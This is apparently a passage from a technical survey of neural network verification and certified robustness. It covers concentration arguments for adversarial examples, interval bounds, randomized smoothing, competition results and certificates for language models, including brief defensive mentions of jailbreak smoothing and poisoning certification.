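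For μ = 10⁻⁶, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −4.75, so at least half of all inputs lie within 4.75 of an error and 99 per cent within 7.1. These distances don't depend on d, but the typical length of an input is √d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so √d is about 388. An attacker can therefore cause an error on half the inputs by changing each by at most 1.2 per cent of the typical length. Cutting the error probability to 10⁻¹⁵ raises this figure only to 2 per cent.

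Zhao gives the argument for data on a sphere, with caps in place of half-spaces. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested it on a simple synthetic data set and found that the error regions of trained networks came close to the theoretical limit. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the reasoning to other spaces with a distance and a probability distribution. For prompts of n independent tokens, a standard inequality shows that reaching an error takes at most √(n ln(1/μ)/2) token changes on average. With 1,000 tokens and μ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 83 changes.

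The argument has two main assumptions. The first is that the error region has positive probability, so the argument doesn't apply to a network with no errors. The second is that the data are concentrated, meaning that slightly expanding any region of substantial probability covers nearly everything. Real data may not be concentrated. If half the photographs in a collection show cats and half show lorries, and no cat picture is close to any lorry picture, then slightly expanding the set of cat pictures never reaches the lorries. The data within each class could still be concentrated, but that would need separate evidence. Prompts also aren't strings of independent tokens, and changing 83 tokens can turn a prompt into a different request. Zhao concludes that concentration alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

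The second assumption does hold for an image with random noise added, because the noise is normal by design. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared the half-space prediction of the distance to an error with the distance its search found. In one case the prediction was 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159. In another the prediction was 0.246 and the search found one at 0.189. The paper also attributes most of the benefit of adversarial training on small images to a lower error rate in noise.

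### Reading the weights

Where the argument applies, lowering the error rate gives little protection unless the rate reaches zero. No feasible number of queries can show that the rate is zero, and cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that queries cannot always reveal bad behaviour on rare inputs.

A verifier, a program that searches for certificates, reads the weights too, so the sampling bound doesn't apply to it. In the spike networks of Berner and colleagues, for example, the biases of the first-layer neurons contain the coordinates of the spike's centre, so anyone who can read them knows where to look. A certificate also needs no assumption about the target's smoothness or the input distribution. The hard part is computing the certificate rather than collecting samples.

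### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation sends a box of inputs through a network at once. For a sum, it adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends, and ReLU acts on each end separately. Wang, Albarghouthi and Jha give these rules in *Abstract Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) and prove them sound, meaning that the computed interval contains every true output.

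Take the network

g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose we want to prove that g is at least 0.05 throughout this box.

| Quantity | Whole box | x₁ from 0.4 to 0.5 | x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Second neuron | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Output | 0 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

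The first attempt gives a lower bound of 0, which neither proves nor refutes the claim. An output of 0 would require the first neuron to be at its lowest, where x₁ = 0.4, and the second at its highest, where x₁ = 0.6. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same x₁. After splitting the box in two, the lower bound is 0.1 in each half, which proves the claim for every point in the box.

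Stronger tools track linear formulas through the network instead of intervals. Both neurons are positive everywhere in this box, so the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and its exact range is 0.2 to 0.6. If a neuron is positive for some inputs in the box and zero for others, the tool bounds the neuron's output between two straight lines or handles the two cases separately. Fifty such neurons could produce 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cases, although a good tool rules out most of them in large groups.

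### Randomized smoothing

Another method puts no limit on the size of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a classifier with a smoothed version, which returns the class that the original gives most often when normal noise of standard deviation σ disturbs every coordinate. If the most common class has probability at least p_A under the noise and no other class exceeds p_B, the smoothed answer stays the same within a straight-line distance of

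R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Setting p_B = 1 − p_A gives the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p_A = 0.9 and 1.16 for p_A = 0.99.

Among all regions that the noisy input hits with probability p_A, a half-space is again the extreme case, because its probability falls fastest as the input moves away from it. After a move of length t, the probability of hitting any such region is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ), which exceeds 1/2 as long as t is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

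This method uses only queries, but it doesn't contradict the sampling lower bound because its certificate covers only the majority vote. A narrow spike in the original classifier barely affects that vote, so the original network may still fail inside the ball even when the vote is certified.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it from noisy samples. If 100,000 samples all give the same class, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius is about 3.8σ. If 10 million samples all agreed, the radius would rise only to 4.8σ. At 99.9 per cent confidence, about one in a thousand certificates could be wrong. This uncertainty comes from the noise samples, so a correct certificate still covers every point in the ball, including any point an attacker chooses. A deployed system also has to estimate the vote from samples, so each answer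 takes many runs of the network and can occasionally differ from the true majority.

Some verification tools offer a weaker probabilistic guarantee. They draw random inputs from the set and bound the outputs for all but a small fraction of such draws. An attacker can choose an input from that fraction, so the guarantee is about average behaviour within the set.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at radius 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This means that no attack within that radius could make the smoothed classifier wrong on more than 51 per cent of the test images, apart from a small sampling uncertainty. A radius of 0.5 allows one pixel value to change by 0.5, but if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by only 0.0013, a third of one brightness level. Normal noise certifies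 only round regions of this kind. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that certify other shapes, and a series of negative results about the method.

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same calculation to certify a failure. It measures an attack's strength by the radius around the altered image within which the smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong class.

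### Networks that are easy to certify

Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how easy they are to certify. The single neuron max(0, 2x₂) agrees with the earlier network g on the whole box, and interval arithmetic gives its exact range at the first attempt. Wang and colleagues prove that an easily certified network always exists. Let f be continuous on a compact set C, and let δ > 0. Then there is a network such that, for every box B inside C, the interval computed for the network lies within [l − δ, u + δ] and contains [l + δ, u − δ], where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B.

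When B is a single point, this is the classical sup-norm theorem. Baader and colleagues proved a version for ReLU networks, and Wang and colleagues extended it to any activation that levels off at two different values, or whose copies can be combined into a function that does. ReLU qualifies because max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there.

The proof divides f into horizontal slices and the input set into a grid. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, a grid with ten cells per axis has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, so nobody could build a network this way.

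Training for certifiability lowers ordinary accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for image classifiers trained with one of the best current methods. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, the best of them classified 85 per cent of test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. Its certified accuracy was 60 per cent when every pixel value could change by 2/255. A narrower network had 84 per cent ordinary accuracy and 66 per cent certified accuracy. At 8/255, the narrower design fell to 57 per cent ordinary and 35 per cent certified accuracy.

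### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition is the best guide to what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 report lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The tool must prove that the property holds for every input in the set or find one that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

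| Networks | Parameters | Input set | Proved | Disproved | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ranges of five flight variables | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | every state in a bounded space of 2 to 6 variables | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |
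| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | every pixel value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | small changes to every pixel | 0 | 36 | 45 |

The figures in the table are for α,β-CROWN. The collision-avoidance problems originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes per problem. The controller problems are the closest to a sup-norm guarantee for a policy, because they cover the whole bounded state space instead of small neighbourhoods of test points. Solving them is feasible because the networks are tiny and have few inputs.

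The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but the transformers multiply activations by one another, which makes the bounds looser. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, verify many transformer problems that earlier methods could not, and their method's advantage grows with network depth. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard tools must fit all their matrices on one processor, and adapt techniques from large-scale training to spread the matrices over several.

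No known general method is fast on every network. One benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT efficiently, and nobody knows an algorithm that does.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the vision-transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark can't be used to tell whether the additional proofs are correct, because its designers had removed most problems with known attacks. Another benchmark has hidden counterexamples to catch incorrect proofs. A simple tool based on a standard gradient attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 but also gave one incorrect result. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Such checks matter more as AI writes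 the verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second, was built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code and had no incorrect results in the main track.

Verifiers mostly model networks as computing with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round at every step. So when an output is very close to the limit, the property can hold in the proof but fail in the deployed network, or the reverse.

The set of inputs a proof covers can also be too small to matter. In one benchmark, a robot's camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so proofs for 93 of its 100 problems give little assurance about a robot that crosses a room.

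### Sets and properties for text

For image classifiers, a reasonable property to prove is that the label stays the same for every input in a small ball around a photograph. Neither the set nor the property carries over easily to language models, because a one-token edit can reverse the correct response, while a complete paraphrase should often leave it unchanged.

The set of all prompts up to some length avoids the need to define small changes, but it is enormous. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try almost every prompt in the set. They recommend sets with a compact description, such as all strings that match a pattern. They also propose approximating the model by a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse, and using samples to test whether the two assign similar probabilities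 to strings. Even if the automaton never produces a forbidden string, a total variation distance of 0.001 between the two means the model could produce a forbidden string in one of every thousand responses. Their construction also needs a table with a row for every string up to a chosen length, which is about 2.5 billion rows for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens.

The competition's text benchmark tests small classifiers whose inputs are sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. Its designers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, generated rewordings, and drew the smallest box around their embeddings. A tool must either prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right class or find a counterexample. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample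 may be a point that no sentence maps to, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The classifiers have about 4,000 parameters each, and the proofs don't cover the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an input set built from tokens. For each word, they take the smallest convex region containing the embeddings of its synonyms, then combine the regions for all positions. If each of 20 words has five options, the set covers about 10¹⁴ sentences without listing them. Verifiers can't yet carry such a set through all of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, so Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time, using sets built from sampled activations. A proof for a whole model would require each layer's outputs to stay within the set verified for the next layer. In one of their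 examples, the verified set is five times too small to meet this requirement.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines interpretability tools that replace part of a model with a simpler network whose features people can label. Safety auditors might use those labels to spot a dangerous request. In one layer of GPT-2, the verifier could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest when the input was reworded. The model itself changed its predicted next token for 21 per cent of rewordings that replaced a single word with a synonym, so the instability isn't only in the tool. The paper also certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2.

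Smoothing can be applied to whole language models because it needs only queries. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin et al., 2025) certifies answers against synonym substitution, and filters the random rewordings by meaning to get tighter bounds with less computation. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence against jailbreaks, alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Its original certificate assumed that changing enough characters always defeats the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that this happens with some probability. If each altered copy independently defeats the attack 80 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds on a majority of 11 copies about 1.2 per cent of the time. That figure applies only to attacks as fragile as the assumption requires, and an attacker can search for a less fragile one.

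Proofs can also cover changes to the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies that a model's output, including an agent's choice of tool, stays the same when an attacker alters a limited part of the training data.

One existing certificate does cover every possible prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a general model L with a small guide model G that has seen only text from the permitted subject. G gives a probability to each response without reading the prompt. The system draws a response y of N tokens from L and returns it only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). After T failed attempts it declines to answer. Each attempt can return y with probability at most L(y|x), and only when that condition holds, so for every prompt x

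probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

This caps the density ratio relative to a model that no prompt can influence. Suppose k = 2, T = 1, and G gives each token of an off-topic 50-token response a probability of 0.01. Then no prompt can make the system return that response with probability above about 10⁻⁷⁰.

The bound is much weaker for a whole category of responses. For all forbidden responses of 50 tokens, it is their total probability under G multiplied by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and nobody can list them to compute that total. Emde and colleagues instead check the bound on a finite sample of forbidden responses. The certificate is possible because G does not see the prompt, but this also limits what it can certify. "Take two tablets twice a day" is ordinary medical text, so G may give it a fairly high probability, but whether it is safe depends on the patient and the drug described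 in the prompt.
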